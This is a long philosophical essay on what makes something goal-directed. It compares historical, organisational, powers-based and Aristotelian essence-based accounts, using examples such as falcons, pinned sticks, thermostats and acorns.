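Hearts are there because they pump blood, and the pumping is a result of their being there. Earlier philosophers such as Carl Hempel had expected a functional explanation to let them infer that hearts exist from the fact that blood needs pumping, but nobody could make that inference. Wright relied on a looser idea of explanation, in which an explanation only has to rule out some alternatives or make them less likely.

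The stick satisfies both of Wright's conditions. It is there because it produces backwash, without which it would drift away, and the backwash results from its being there. Producing backwash is therefore the stick's function on Wright's formula. Godfrey-Smith gives a similar case, adapted from Christopher Boorse, in which a small rock holds up a larger one in a fast-moving stream. The small rock is there because it holds up the large one, since the current would otherwise wash it away. The formula therefore counts holding up the large rock as the small rock's function.

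Neither case has to involve any benefit, so Bedau can use them to argue that history without value isn't enough. Most defenders of Wright's approach, called the etiological account because it appeals to causes, have instead restricted the kind of history that counts.

### Selection and copying

In 1984, Ruth Millikan limited functions to things that belong to a lineage formed by reproduction or copying. Very roughly, a thing's function is whatever earlier members of its lineage did that explains, through selection, why the present members exist. Karen Neander defended a similar theory. Godfrey-Smith accepts the restriction to lineages but counts only recent selection, so that a function explains why a trait has lasted rather than how it first arose. The stick did not inherit its position from earlier sticks that produced backwash, and the small rock is not a copy of anything, so neither has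 a function on these theories.

The best argument for this "selected effects" theory is that it explains how an effect can help account for the thing that produces it. Garson's example is zebra stripes, which probably deter biting flies. Suppose that 1% of an ancestral population has stripes, that offspring inherit their parents' coats, and that striped animals leave 5% more offspring because flies bite them less. The ratio of striped to plain animals then grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation. Striped animals make up 99% of the population once the ratio has risen from 1/99 to 99, which takes ln 9801 / ln 1.05, or about 188 generations. The zebras alive at that point have stripes partly because stripes deterred flies from biting their ancestors.

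The theory also allows for failure, because a trait has the function its history gave it even when its present condition prevents it from performing that function. A heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping.

On an analogous account of goals, a behaviour is directed at an outcome if it occurs because behaviour of that kind has led to that outcome before. This would handle several cases that the counterfactual account could not. Cats crouch at mouseholes because crouching there has led to mice, not cream, in their own lives or their ancestors'. A bird of prey that now only wounds its prey is still trying to kill it if it hunts because its ancestors' hunting led to kills.

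However, the restriction to copying makes the theory less general. Fred Dretske proposed that an inner state can acquire the function of indicating something when an animal learns to use the state to control its movements. Such a state need not be copied from an earlier one. Garson therefore extends the theory to things that last longer than others of their kind without reproducing. He defines a function of a trait as an activity that caused the trait's "differential reproduction" or "differential retention" in a population. For example, some neurons outlast others because of what they do. An infant may also learn that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a soft one, and the piercing cry persists as a result.

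The extension brings back the liberality objection. On a beach, hard rocks outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks hardness has the function of resisting erosion. Garson replied that selection requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, and that one rock's erosion doesn't affect another's. Neander then suggested a pile of rocks that the waves grind together. Garson answered that each rock affects only its neighbours, but members of a population interact with many others. So Peter Schulte imagined rocks tumbling down a mountain and hitting one another. Sticks jammed at a bend in a river could raise the same problem, if the long ones kept knocking the short ones loose.

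Garson accepts that Schulte's criticism requires a substantive change to his theory, but he points out that the restriction to copying does not avoid the problem either. Bedau argued that clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection, and a crystal that fails to split is not malfunctioning. Kenneth Schaffner described a machine that copies any ball bearing that falls into certain gaps. If smooth bearings happen to fall in more often, the machine will fill with them, but their smoothness does not seem to have a function.

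### Duplicates without a past

If selection history is necessary for having a goal, a physical duplicate of a falcon could lack goals. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a tree in a swamp and rearranging the particles into a physical duplicate of a man. This "Swampman" has a normally beating heart, but it has no ancestors, so its heart was not selected for pumping. A falcon formed in the same way would dive at a pigeon and follow its turns just as an ordinary falcon does, but on the historical account it would not be diving in order to catch the pigeon. On Garson's broader theory, it might soon acquire functions through learning, but not before its first dive.

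Many defenders of the historical account dismiss Swampman as science fiction. They can also say that they are not analysing what people have in mind when they use the word "function". Garson offers the account as a theoretical definition, like "water is H₂O", that should fit how biologists use the word, and biologists do not study creatures made by lightning.

Nguyen's example is harder to dismiss because he expects it to happen. He imagines the first living cell that biologists build entirely from non-living molecules, and calls it Eve. One part stores the information that controls the cell, another, the "metabolizer", takes in resources and uses them for growth and repair, and a container holds everything together. Nguyen reports that by 2016 Steen Rasmussen's team had achieved much of this separately, though not the self-replication of DNA. Eve would die without the metabolizer, so Nguyen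 concludes that this part has a biological function even though Eve has no parents and no history of selection.

Nguyen uses a second cell, Steve, to answer the objection that the function comes from the scientists' intentions. Steve matches Eve particle for particle, but its maker, Alice, has hit her head and confuses the parts, so she intends Steve's metabolizer to store information. The metabolizer still keeps Steve alive by processing resources, so it seems to have that biological function even though nobody intended it to.

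A historical theorist can answer by distinguishing two senses of "function". In Robert Cummins's 1975 sense, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the larger system, regardless of history. Godfrey-Smith accepts both senses, so he can say that Eve's metabolizer has a function in Cummins's sense but not in Wright's. That answer is reasonable for a cell's parts, but it does not help with the swamp falcon. Most people would say that the bird has the goal of catching the pigeon, in the same sense as any other falcon, and not merely that its wings contribute to its flight.

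### Systems that keep themselves going

Eve's information, metabolism and container would each fail without the other two. The organisational account treats this kind of mutual dependence as the source of functions and goals. On this view, a system is goal-directed if its own activities sustain the conditions it needs to exist, and a part has a function if it helps maintain the whole.

Nahas and Sachs, in *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?*, explain the account in terms of work and constraints. A constraint channels energy so that it does work, as the barrel of a cannon channels an explosion to launch a ball. Constraints wear out, and renewing them takes work. People do this work for machines, while living things use some of the energy they channel to rebuild their own constraints. Each constraint maintains another, in a chain that leads back to the first. Matteo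 Mossio and his colleagues call this mutual dependence "closure of constraints", though the system remains open to energy and matter from outside.

This arrangement supplies a standard of success that requires neither ancestors nor observers. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, argue that pumping blood is the heart's function because the liver, the lungs and the rest of the body depend on it for their own maintenance. They also depend on the rate of pumping, so a heart that beats steadily but too slowly is failing. Likewise, if an animal's diseased organs hold the water in its blood at a harmful level, that level is wrong because the animal's other parts cannot keep going at it. On this account, Swampman's heart would have its function from the first beat. A plant might have interests because it has to keep itself in existence, which could explain what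 Bedau left unexplained.

### Flames, vortices and the stick's backwash

Many things besides organisms keep themselves going. A candle flame melts wax, which rises through the wick and feeds the flame. A vortex lasts as long as water flows through it and can survive small disturbances. Physicists call such things dissipative structures because they need a continuous flow of energy or matter. If self-maintenance were enough for having a goal, flames and vortices would have goals too.

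Barandiaran and Rama grant that a vortex is a simple dissipative structure, but say that living things do more. An organism produces its own parts and marks itself off from its surroundings, for example by making a membrane. A flame doesn't make its wax or wick, and a vortex doesn't make its water. They acknowledge that other researchers dispute whether this distinction is clear. Terrence Deacon instead argues that a flame or whirlpool is purely a product of its surroundings, and that goals appear only when two or more dissipative systems support each other and keep each other from breaking down.

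The distinction is hard to maintain because any test for closure requires deciding what counts as a constraint. Nahas and Sachs report Cusimano and Sterner's objection that this choice depends on the researcher's interests, so a candle flame might qualify. The hot gas above a flame, for instance, rises and draws in fresh air. A researcher who counts this air current as a constraint can say that the burning and the current maintain each other, while one who counts only solid parts will find no such loop.

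The stick raises the same difficulty. On the most natural description it has no goal, because the backwash maintains only the stick's position, and the wood would exist just as well downstream. But one could instead treat the whole arrangement of stick, rock and swirling water as the system. The stick's position shapes the current, which in turn holds the stick in place. If both count as constraints, the arrangement maintains itself. Barandiaran and Rama can still exclude it because the arrangement doesn't produce the stick, the rock or the water, so self-production does more to exclude the stick than closure does.

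Nahas and Sachs think the importance of this problem depends on the purpose of the account. A biologist who uses closure to model how the body regulates blood sugar doesn't need it to exclude flames, and may benefit from a model that applies widely. A philosopher who wants to know what a goal *is* must either exclude flames or explain why they have goals. Description-dependence is therefore a serious fault in an answer to the question about the falcon and the marble, even if it does no harm in biological research.

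### From functions to goals

Most of the literature on history and self-maintenance is about functions, and an account of functions doesn't automatically give one of goals. Before Wright, many philosophers explained a part's function as its contribution to some goal. Godfrey-Smith observes that in Wright's theory, goals "drop out of the picture", because all that matters is whether an effect explains why the thing is there.

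The plankton that rise and sink to keep their light constant are a difficult case for a historical account of goals, since natural selection probably favoured the movement for some other benefit, such as avoiding predators. If a goal were the effect that selection favoured, the plankton's goal would be avoiding predators rather than keeping the light constant. A historical theorist can reply that selection also favoured keeping the light constant, as a means of avoiding predators. But then selection favoured at least two outcomes, and we can't determine from that history which of them the plankton are pursuing.

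New goals are another problem, since no falcon's ancestors were selected for catching this particular pigeon. Millikan has an answer, which Garson describes when discussing his critic Brandon Conley. If a mechanism has the function of producing things that do a certain job, those things can have a "derived" function without any selection history of their own. A falcon's brain might have the function of producing pursuits of whatever prey is nearby, and the pursuit of this pigeon would derive its goal from that function. This is plausible for hunting, but when scientists search for an element that does not exist, it is much harder to say which inherited function gives the search its goal.

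Barandiaran and Rama's theory of goals starts from attractors, the states in which a system tends to end up, but they argue that a goal cannot simply be an attractor. If it were, wherever an agent ended up would count as its goal, so the agent could never fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. An agent also moves on to other goals once it reaches one, whereas a marble stays at the bottom of a bowl. They propose that a goal is a temporary attractor in a landscape that the agent helps to shape. They compare this landscape to an elastic sheet with a ball on it, and identify agency with the reshaping of the sheet rather than with the ball.

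These goals are nested. Someone who wants ginger ale in a favourite glass has to find both the drink and the glass. If the refrigerator is empty, they can try the pantry, the shop or a café, and if every means fails, they may have to give up the drink and pursue the wider goal, such as feeling at ease at a party, in another way. At the top is the maintenance of the agent's whole organisation of habits and skills, which Barandiaran and Rama distinguish from mere bodily survival. For behaviour to be goal-directed, they require that

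1. the agent starts it in relation to a goal,
2. the agent adjusts it, by compensating for disturbances or trying other means, and
3. it ends in a way that makes sense given the goal, such as moving on after success, or persisting or giving up after failure.

A hunting falcon appears to meet all three requirements. It starts hunting when it is hungry, changes course when the pigeon does, and stops once it has eaten. The marble meets none of them, though its motion may resemble the second. But each requirement mentions a goal, so the list can't define a goal without the theory of attractors, whose exact mathematics Barandiaran and Rama leave open.

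Some goals also seem not to serve self-maintenance. Pacific salmon swim upstream to spawn and then die, which ends their habits and skills as well as their bodies. Saying that the salmon's lineage maintains itself would assign the goal to the lineage instead of the fish. A homing missile is a more extreme case, because it reaches its target only by destroying itself. An organisational theorist can attribute the missile's goal to its builders, but a missile that came about by accident would have no builders. It would keep nothing in existence, have no history of selection and perhaps benefit no one, yet it would follow a turning aircraft just as closely.

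## Goal-directedness as a basic power

If a homing missile that came about by accident has a goal, the goal must come from what the missile is like now. On the behavioural account, the missile has a goal because of what it would do. Realists about powers also think the goal belongs to the missile as it is now, but they use the goal to explain what the missile would do. On their view, it would follow an aircraft through a turn because it is directed at the aircraft.

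The reversal comes from a wider dispute about properties. Categoricalists, as Tugby describes them, hold that a thing's properties determine how it is but not what it does. On their view, a thing's mass affects its motion only because of laws of nature, which are external to the thing and could have been different. Powers theorists hold that anything with mass must attract other masses and resist acceleration, because that is part of what mass is. Likewise, they hold that solubility is a real property of salt, and that this property makes it true that the salt would dissolve if someone put it in water.

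A power's manifestation is the outcome it is a power for. Salt that stays dry forever is still soluble, so a power can be directed at a manifestation that never occurs. If goal-directedness is a power, missing a goal is an ordinary case of a power not manifesting.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman hoped to explain dispositions without "occult powers". Kroll replies in *Teleological Dispositions* that even a perfect conditional analysis would only specify when a thing has a disposition, not what the disposition is. He adds that some of the most basic properties in physics, such as charge and spin, seem to be dispositions.

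### Tugby's proposal

Tugby suggests that a goal-directed state is a power of a complex system with a plastic and persistent profile. He keeps Nagel's description of how goal-directed systems behave, but treats the behaviour as a result of the goal-directedness. On his view, the system's goal is the manifestation the power is directed at.

Ehring's bird of prey, which only ever wounds its prey, can therefore still have the goal of killing. Tugby says it has the power to kill as long as it has the right anatomy and psychology, even if another feature of the bird interferes with that power. Goals can also be latent. A heat-seeking missile in its holding bay isn't seeking anything, but it already has the power that will guide it after launch.

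According to Tugby, the main advantage of powers is that they explain both how a system can miss its goal and what makes counterfactuals about the system true. The explanation applies to both animals and machines. Because a power can be intrinsic to its bearer, a falcon formed by lightning would have a goal on its first dive, and so would the accidental missile. Natural selection can still explain why so many animals have the powers they do. Tugby claims only that people who accept powers can use them to explain goals, and doesn't claim to have proved that powers exist.

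It is less clear that powers determine *which* goal a system has. A cat crouching at a mousehole has the power to catch mice and the power to reach a bowl of cream, and both are plastic and persistent. Tugby distinguishes immediate powers from iterated ones, which are powers to acquire a power. A benevolent doctor is physically capable of murder, but would need a radical change of character to acquire the immediate power to commit it. The cat needs no such change to go after cream, so this distinction does not identify its goal. A defender of the powers account would have to say that only the power to catch mice is active while the cat crouches, and then explain what makes a power active.

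### Grounding without reduction

Some philosophers, including David Armstrong and David Lewis, hold that only fundamental things, such as particles, have genuine properties. On that view, falcons and thermostats strictly have no powers, though it may be useful to talk as if they did. Tugby replies that biologists and psychologists explain things that a description of particles would leave obscure, such as what the thymus does. He therefore accepts higher-level powers where they help explain things, and allows that lower-level powers may ground them.

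Some powers ground another when a system has the latter because it has the former. The grounded power may still be distinct from the powers that ground it, and a theory may still need to include it. In a thermostat, a metal strip has the power to bend as it warms, a switch to close a circuit, and a heater to warm the air. When these parts are wired together, their powers ground the whole system's power to hold a room at 20°C. The system would still have that power if an electronic sensor replaced the strip. Tugby notes that this variety of possible mechanisms might suggest that kinds such as *thermostat* are in some sense irreducible.

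A reductionist can reply that an engineer who knew the parts and the wiring could work out everything the thermostat would do, although none of the parts is directed at 20°C. Tugby could answer that the calculation relies on the powers of the parts, which are still directed at something. But those powers are directed at bending, closing a circuit and giving off heat. The claim that the *goal* is irreducible then depends on how much the higher-level power helps to explain. Nagel agreed that talk of goals is useful to biologists but denied that this usefulness revealed a further kind of property.

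### Three accounts of directedness

Suppose a thermostat controls the heater in a hall where nobody shuts the windows. The thermostat is set to 20°C and the heater runs all winter, but the hall never gets above 17°C. It would reach 20°C if the windows were shut. A powers theorist says the system is directed at 20°C all winter, and there are at least three accounts of what that means.

George Molnar and U. T. Place explained the directedness of powers by comparing it with intentionality, the aboutness of thought. A person can think about a unicorn even though there are none. Molnar concluded that powers are states of *physical* intentionality. On this view, the heating system would be directed at a hall at 20°C much as a thought is directed at a unicorn. Electrons would also have intentional states, since they have powers such as charge.

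Few powers theorists have followed Molnar, and Tugby reviews their objections. Anna Marmodoro points out that a person can have a belief about something without striving for it, whereas an activated power works to bring about its manifestation. Stephen Mumford observes that an arrow can be directed at a target without being about it. Molnar also argued that powers can be indeterminate, as thoughts can. Someone may think of a pint pot on a bar without thinking of any particular spot, and nobody can predict exactly where an electron will land after passing through two slits. Alexander Bird replied that the cases differ because the thinker leaves out a detail, while the electron's future is not yet settled. The objections leave Molnar with an analogy between powers and thoughts, which is not enough to explain how a heater can be directed at a temperature.

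Bird and Tugby treat directedness as a relation between properties. Tugby describes a graph in which each power is a node, connected to the type of outcome it is for. The heating system's power is connected to the property of being at 20°C, whether or not this hall ever reaches 20°C. Armstrong complained that an unmanifested power "points to a thing that does not exist". Tugby replies that the power is directed at a *type* of outcome, and only a particular instance of that type fails to occur.

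The hall is an easy case because many other rooms are at 20°C. But a controller could be set to hold a furnace at a temperature that nothing in the universe ever reaches. Aristotelians about properties believe that a type exists only if it has at least one instance, so Tugby argues that they would have to deny that the controller has a power directed at that temperature. He prefers a Platonic view, on which types are abstract entities that can exist without instances. Anyone reluctant to believe in abstract entities will think this assumes too much to explain a thermostat. David Oderberg, who also thinks powers are directed at ends, doubts that Platonism brings any significant gain.

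Kroll takes directedness as basic. In *Teleological Dispositions*, he identifies the disposition to do *M* in conditions *C* with the property of being in a state directed at the end that one does *M* when *C*. When the disposition is activated, either *M* happens immediately or a process directed at *M* begins, which would reach its end if it continued without interruption.

In the hall, the cold activates the system's power and starts a process directed at 20°C. In one sense nothing interrupts this process, since the heater runs all winter, so Kroll has to count the open windows as a hindrance. He thinks this is justified because a process with an end has a normal outcome, and a hindrance is whatever keeps the process from that outcome. This is not circular for him, since he does not define ends by counterfactuals. But because what counts as a hindrance depends on the end, an observer who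 wondered whether the process was directed at 17°C or 20°C could not use the principle to find out.

McKitrick (2017), in *Indirect Directness*, asks what end a power is directed at. If a fragile glass is directed at breaking when struck, it seems to be partly directed at getting struck, which is implausible. A thermostat would likewise be partly directed at its room getting cold. If the glass is directed at breaking only while something strikes it, it isn't directed at anything the rest of the time, and a thermostat in a warm room would similarly have no latent goal.

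McKitrick also questions Kroll's distinction between the stimulus for a disposition and its activation. Kroll uses it to explain why a vase in bubble wrap may fall without breaking. The fall is the stimulus, but the wrapping keeps the fall from activating the vase's disposition to break. She objects that if activation is just the start of the process that leads to breaking, Kroll's principle is trivial. If activation is a separate event, it is hard to see what independent evidence there could be for it. The same objection applies to the crouching cat. If we can tell that the cat's power to catch mice is active only by knowing that its crouching is directed at a mouse, then activation cannot explain why the mouse is the goal.

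### Salt, marbles and the threshold

All three accounts apply to a lump of salt as easily as to a thermostat. If every power counts as goal-directed, salt has the goal of dissolving. Tugby reports that Nancy Cartwright is willing to call all powers goal-directed, in the sense that a power's nature limits the kinds of outcome it can influence. This view needs no threshold, but it uses "goal" in a very weak sense, since people who deny that salt has goals can agree that its nature limits what it can do.

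Kroll avoids the conclusion by separating ends from goals. He says that his notion of directedness "outstrips talk of goals, purposes, design, and function", and he applies it to the expansion of the universe, which he thinks has no goal. Tugby similarly holds that all powers are end-directed, but only the plastic and persistent powers of complex systems are goal-directed. His example of a power that is end-directed but not goal-directed is a marble's tendency to roll. If someone pushes a rolling marble off course, it doesn't adjust its direction to get back.

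A marble in a bowl, however, does return to the bottom. If the marble and bowl together have a power to bring the marble there, that power seems to be plastic and persistent. Tugby could deny that they form a system with a power of its own. But he accepts higher-level powers that help explain what happens, and this one would explain why the marble keeps ending up in the same place.

Tugby points out that dispositions come in degrees, as when one glass is more fragile than another, so a theory based on powers can easily allow degrees of goal-directedness. This leaves open how much plasticity and persistence a system needs to have any goal at all. Braithwaite required only that a plastic system reach its goal in more than one set of conditions, and salt meets that standard because it dissolves in both warm and cold water. Tugby is inclined to accept goals even where plasticity and persistence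 are fairly low. He acknowledges that with a low threshold, most or even all powers might count as goal-directed, which is close to Cartwright's view.

The threshold could be higher. Tugby also says that, in mechanistic terms, goal-directed powers are the kind that negative feedback systems have. That would exclude the marble, but it would also exclude a heating system that responds only to an outdoor sensor. With either threshold, the account relies on plasticity, persistence or feedback to distinguish falcons from marbles, as the behavioural account did. Calling the result a power doesn't make the two easier to distinguish, so a critic who rejected the behavioural account because of the marble has no reason to prefer this one.

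### Impossible goals

People can also pursue impossible goals, such as squaring the circle with ruler and compass. It seems odd to say that they have a power to square the circle. Barbara Vetter, who ties powers closely to possibility, denies that there are powers with impossible manifestations, whereas Jenkins and Nolan argue that some exist. Tugby thinks the answer depends on the kind of impossibility.

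Ehring imagined a man called Smith who tries to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light. The laws of physics rule this out, but Tugby argues that the property of travelling faster than light may exist as a Platonic type. Scientists, for example, seem to know truths about frictionless surfaces, even though none could exist in a world like ours. Smith's behaviour could be directed at such a type.

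Tugby's other example is an attempt to prove a mathematical conjecture that is necessarily false. Trying to square the circle is a similar case. He finds it hard to see how there could be types whose instances are *logically* impossible, so his Platonism does not help here. If such attempts have goals, he says, they may involve a separate kind of goal-directedness that doesn't rest on a power. One option is to treat intentional action separately, since people can intend the impossible. He admits this would make the theory less unified. Molnar's account has an advantage, because a thought can be about something impossible and a state of physical intentionality presumably could be too.

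Kroll's principle about uninterrupted processes gives a stricter result. No amount of uninterrupted work with ruler and compass would square the circle, so on this principle no process is directed at that end. Kroll discusses a similar case, in which a boy called Frank recites the prime numbers in order but can never finish because there are infinitely many. Kroll says that Frank is enumerating *some* of the primes, not all of them. That fairly describes what Frank is doing, but if he has set out to list them all, it leaves out his goal.

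Another of Kroll's examples suggests that the difficulty arises even for goals well short of impossible. Mary, who is delusional and a very bad swimmer, enters the sea near Boston to swim across the Atlantic, and drowns after an hour. Kroll says that she was trying to swim to the other side but was not swimming there. On his theory, her swim was not directed at the far shore, although reaching it was plainly her goal. She also lacked the power to cross in the way that Ehring's bird has the power to kill. Tugby might say that she had an iterated power, because she could have trained for years and become a great swimmer. But the benevolent doctor has only an iterated power to murder, and murder is not the doctor's present goal, whereas crossing that day was Mary's.

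### Essential to the power or to its bearer

For the powers theorists discussed here, directedness is essential to a power. No property could be solubility without being directed at dissolving. It doesn't follow that an object that has the power has it essentially. A live wire may be dead an hour later and still be the same wire. Turning a thermostat's dial from 20°C to 22°C replaces one power with another without destroying the thermostat. Tugby suggests that many powers are also essential to their possessors, but that is a further claim. A falcon's power to hunt could be directed at catching prey even if the falcon could lose that power and remain a falcon.

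## The proposal that goals follow from what a thing is

A falcon that could lose its power to hunt and still be a falcon would have its goal only for as long as the power lasted. Philosophers in the tradition of Aristotle usually make a stronger claim. They think that some goals belong to what a thing is, so that nothing could be a falcon without tending towards the ends that falcons have. This suggests a definition:

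*E* is a goal of *x* if and only if *x*'s tending towards *E* follows from *x*'s essential properties, and not from *x*'s circumstances.

On the counterfactual account, whether an end-state is a goal depends only on whether the thing would reach or keep it. On this essence-based account, it also depends on why. If the surroundings are responsible, the end-state isn't a goal, however reliably the thing returns to it.

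### From irreducible dispositions to essences

Kodaj's account of "spooky" teleology, the kind that modern science supposedly abolished, comes close to this definition but doesn't reach it. He requires that the plastic and persistent disposition not reduce to the properties of the thing's parts or of anything distinct from the thing. A stick pinned against a rock in a river fails this condition because its disposition to stay there depends on the rock and the current.

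An irreducible property need not be essential to the thing that has it, nor an essential property irreducible. Salt's solubility may be part of what salt is even if it reduces to the behaviour of sodium and chloride ions. A person might acquire an irreducible desire, lose it a day later and remain the same person. Kodaj ties goals to natures only in a footnote, where he calls teleology intrinsic if directedness, or the capacity for it, is part of the thing's nature. He thinks that plants may well have intrinsic teleology and that television sets do not.

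One of Kodaj's arguments can be adapted to get from irreducibility to essence. Suppose a rat's disposition to find food cannot be reduced to anything else, including the rat's other properties. The disposition still implies many counterfactuals, such as that the rat would reach the food from the north entrance and would climb over a hurdle. Kodaj argues that only the goal unifies these counterfactuals, so the goal is part of what explains the behaviour. An essentialist can reply that what a rat is also unifies them. Requiring the disposition to follow from the thing's essence, instead of being irreducible, gives the essence-based account. That account no longer mentions plasticity or persistence, though a defender could treat them as part of what "tending" means.

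### Two notions of essence

Philosophers understand "essential" in two ways. On the modal notion, a property is essential to a thing if the thing has it in every possible situation where it exists. On the definitional notion, an essential property is part of what the thing is, and so belongs in a correct answer to "What is it?" Both notions go back at least to Aristotle. The modal notion became the usual one in the twentieth century, partly because logicians had learned to reason precisely about possibility and necessity.

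Fine (1992), in *Essence and Modality*, which appeared in print in 1994, argued that the modal notion is too broad. He accepted that a thing necessarily has its essential properties, at least if it exists, but denied that every property it has necessarily is essential to it. His best-known example is Socrates and the set whose only member is Socrates. On standard views about sets, the argument runs as follows:

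1. Necessarily, if Socrates exists, the set exists too.
2. Necessarily, if both exist, Socrates is a member of the set.
3. So, necessarily, if Socrates exists, he is a member of the set.
4. So, on the modal notion, belonging to the set is essential to Socrates.

The conclusion seems false. A complete account of what Socrates is need not mention any sets, and nothing in the nature of a person requires sets to exist. But having Socrates as its member is part of what the set is. The modal notion doesn't capture this asymmetry, since neither Socrates nor the set could exist without the other.

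The argument also works without sets. Socrates is necessarily distinct from the Eiffel Tower, but that is not part of what he is. It is also necessary that if Socrates exists, there are infinitely many prime numbers, but this has nothing to do with his nature. Fine argues that a necessary truth can have its source in the nature of one thing and not another, and that calling a truth necessary doesn't identify that source. He compares necessity to the beliefs of a community, where the community counts as believing whatever at least one member believes. Nobody can work out what each thing contributes to the necessary truths from those truths alone, just as nobody could work out which beliefs a given member holds from the whole collection.

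The difference between the notions changes which goals a thing has. On the modal notion, the essence-based account becomes

*E* is a goal of *x* if and only if □(*x* exists → *x* tends towards *E*),

where "□" means "necessarily". The pinned stick would then have the goal of remaining distinct from the Eiffel Tower, because it would keep that state from any starting point and through any disturbance. Kodaj's requirement that persistence not be vacuous would remove this example, since nothing could threaten to make the stick identical to the tower. But it would not remove others. Suppose that an oak seedling essentially tends to grow into a large tree. A solid trunk necessarily keeps other trunks out of the space it fills, so the seedling also necessarily tends to keep other trees out of some region. On the modal notion, keeping them out would be one of its goals. On the definitional notion,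 a defender can say that this tendency has its source partly in the nature of solid bodies in general, and not only in what an oak is. The essence-based account therefore needs the definitional notion, on which *E* is a goal of *x* if and only if it is true in virtue of what *x* is that *x* tends towards *E*.

A drawback of the definitional notion is that people can agree about everything that is necessary or possible for a thing and still disagree about its essence. In Fine's example, two philosophers agree in this way about a person, a mind and a body, but one thinks that a mind and a body are abstractions from a person, and the other thinks that a person and a mind are abstractions from a body. Similarly, two biologists could agree about what a falcon would do in every possible situation and still disagree about which of its tendencies come from what it is. No experiment on the falcon's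 behaviour would settle their disagreement, so the essence-based account lacks the simple test that made the behavioural account attractive.

### The stick on dry land and the acorn

If somebody lifts the pinned stick out of the river, it is still the same stick, but it no longer tends to stay against the rock. That tendency therefore isn't part of what the stick is, so staying pinned isn't one of its goals on either notion of essence. The same reasoning applies to a marble. By contrast, a falcon's tendency to catch prey plausibly follows from its being a falcon, although which pigeon it chases depends on which pigeons are there.

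A critic can answer that the stick on the bank still has its tendency to stay pinned, because it would do so if somebody put it back in the current against the rock. The defender can't simply dismiss conditional tendencies like this, because an acorn's tendency to become an oak is also conditional. An acorn on a shelf doesn't grow, and most acorns in a wood rot or get eaten. An acorn becomes an oak only if it has soil, water, warmth and some luck.

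The two cases differ in how much the outcome depends on the thing itself and how much on its surroundings. The current would also hold a bone or a length of plastic pipe against the rock if it were about the same size and weight as the stick. A pebble planted in place of the acorn would not grow, and a beechnut planted in the same soil would grow into a beech. An acorn planted in a different wood would still grow into an oak if it grew at all, because the soil and water determine whether it grows but not what it grows into.

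These replacements are good evidence about where a tendency comes from, but they can't define what it means for a tendency to follow from an essence. Oaks and beeches both grow towards the light, so replacing one with the other wouldn't change that outcome, but growing towards the light could still be part of what each of them is. The stick's rigidity helps to keep it in place, and it might be essential to the stick too. A defender therefore has to explain why an oak's nature plus some soil gives the acorn a goal, while rigidity plus a current doesn't give the stick one. The natural answer is that soil only allows a tendency to operate, while the rock and the current supply the direction. That answer is plausible for these two examples, but it relies on a distinction between allowing and directing that the definition doesn't explain.

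Whether an acorn has a goal also depends on what an acorn is. If we define it by its origin, as the nut of an oak tree, nothing about its future follows directly from the definition. Aristotelians avoid this by treating the acorn as containing an oak at an early stage of life, and they count an oak's way of growing as part of what an oak is.

### Aristotle on natures

In the second book of the *Physics*, Aristotle defines a thing's nature as an inner source of its changing and staying at rest, which belongs to it in its own right and not by accident. He illustrates the last clause with a doctor who cures himself. The source of the cure is inside the patient, but only because the patient happens to be a doctor, so the cure doesn't come from his nature as a patient. Aristotle also takes an example from the sophist Antiphon. If someone buried a wooden bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot,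 the shoot would grow into wood, not another bed, because wood has a source of growth in itself, while the shape of a bed comes from a carpenter.

*Teleological Essentialism* (Rose and Nichols, 2019) quotes a passage from a little later in the same book, where Aristotle argues that swallows build nests and spiders spin webs both by nature and for an end. He says that plants likewise grow leaves to shade their fruit and send their roots down for nourishment. He distinguishes a thing's matter from its form, which is roughly what makes it the kind of thing it is, and says that "the form is the end". For a living thing, then, the goal is the essence itself, whereas in the essence-based account the goal only follows from the essence. The end of an oak's growth, for example, is to become and be a fully developed oak.

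Aristotle's physics also gave natural places to lifeless things, such as the centre of the universe for a stone. In 2006, John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan tried to describe what such a stone would do without mentioning its nature. According to Kodaj, they proposed roughly that, at every moment, the stone takes whichever available path moves it towards its end fastest for at least a short time afterwards. They consider only a short time because a stone falling down a well drops into a bucket, even though going round the bucket would get it to the centre sooner.

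Kodaj's counterexample is an imaginary Moon Stone. Every five seconds it jumps 99.9% of the remaining distance to the Moon, or the whole distance once it is within a kilometre. Between jumps it falls towards the centre of the Earth exactly as Hawthorne and Nolan describe. If it starts 380,000 km away, it is about 380 km from the Moon after one jump, about 380 metres after two, and on the surface after three. By their criterion, its goal for those fifteen seconds is the centre of the Earth, although it is plainly heading for the Moon. Kodaj adds that the criterion is hard to apply to goals other than places, because a general may delay a campaign to win it more decisively. An Aristotelian could conclude that a thing's nature determines its goal and that its path is only evidence of that goal.

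### Forms, powers and kinds

Thomists, who follow the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas, developed Aristotle's idea into a theory of substantial forms. A substantial form makes matter into a particular kind of thing, such as an oak, which ceases to exist if its matter loses that form. The arrangement of planks in a bed is only an accidental form, because the wood remains wood without it. On this view, a thing's inherent goals come from its substantial form, while a bed's purpose depends on the people who make and use it.

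The Thomist philosopher Edward Feser, in an essay on the Thomistic Institute's website, says that lifeless things have these goals too. In his example, the phosphorus in a match head is inherently directed at producing flame and heat, although it isn't an organ and needn't serve the good of any larger whole. Feser thinks that most of the teleology in nature is like this. This conflicts with Bedau's view that nothing has a goal unless something benefits.

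Oderberg (2017), in *Finality revived*, gives a more detailed account of how lifeless things can act for ends. He thinks all powers display "specific indifference". A power is specific because it has only a limited range of manifestations, and indifferent because the circumstances can vary within that range. Salt dissolves in certain liquids but never grows leaves or turns into gold in them, and it makes no difference whether the water is in a glass or a bucket. A liquid's temperature may not matter for dissolving one substance but be essential for dissolving another, and only experiments can show which.

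Indifference to circumstances resembles plasticity, but nothing in Oderberg's account corresponds to persistence, since salt makes no compensating change when something keeps it dry. He suggests tentatively that a final cause, the end for which a thing acts, is a higher-order property that governs how the thing's structure and composition behave. This property doesn't push the salt towards the water, because something else would then have to direct the push, and so on without end. He counts the property as part of the essence of salt.

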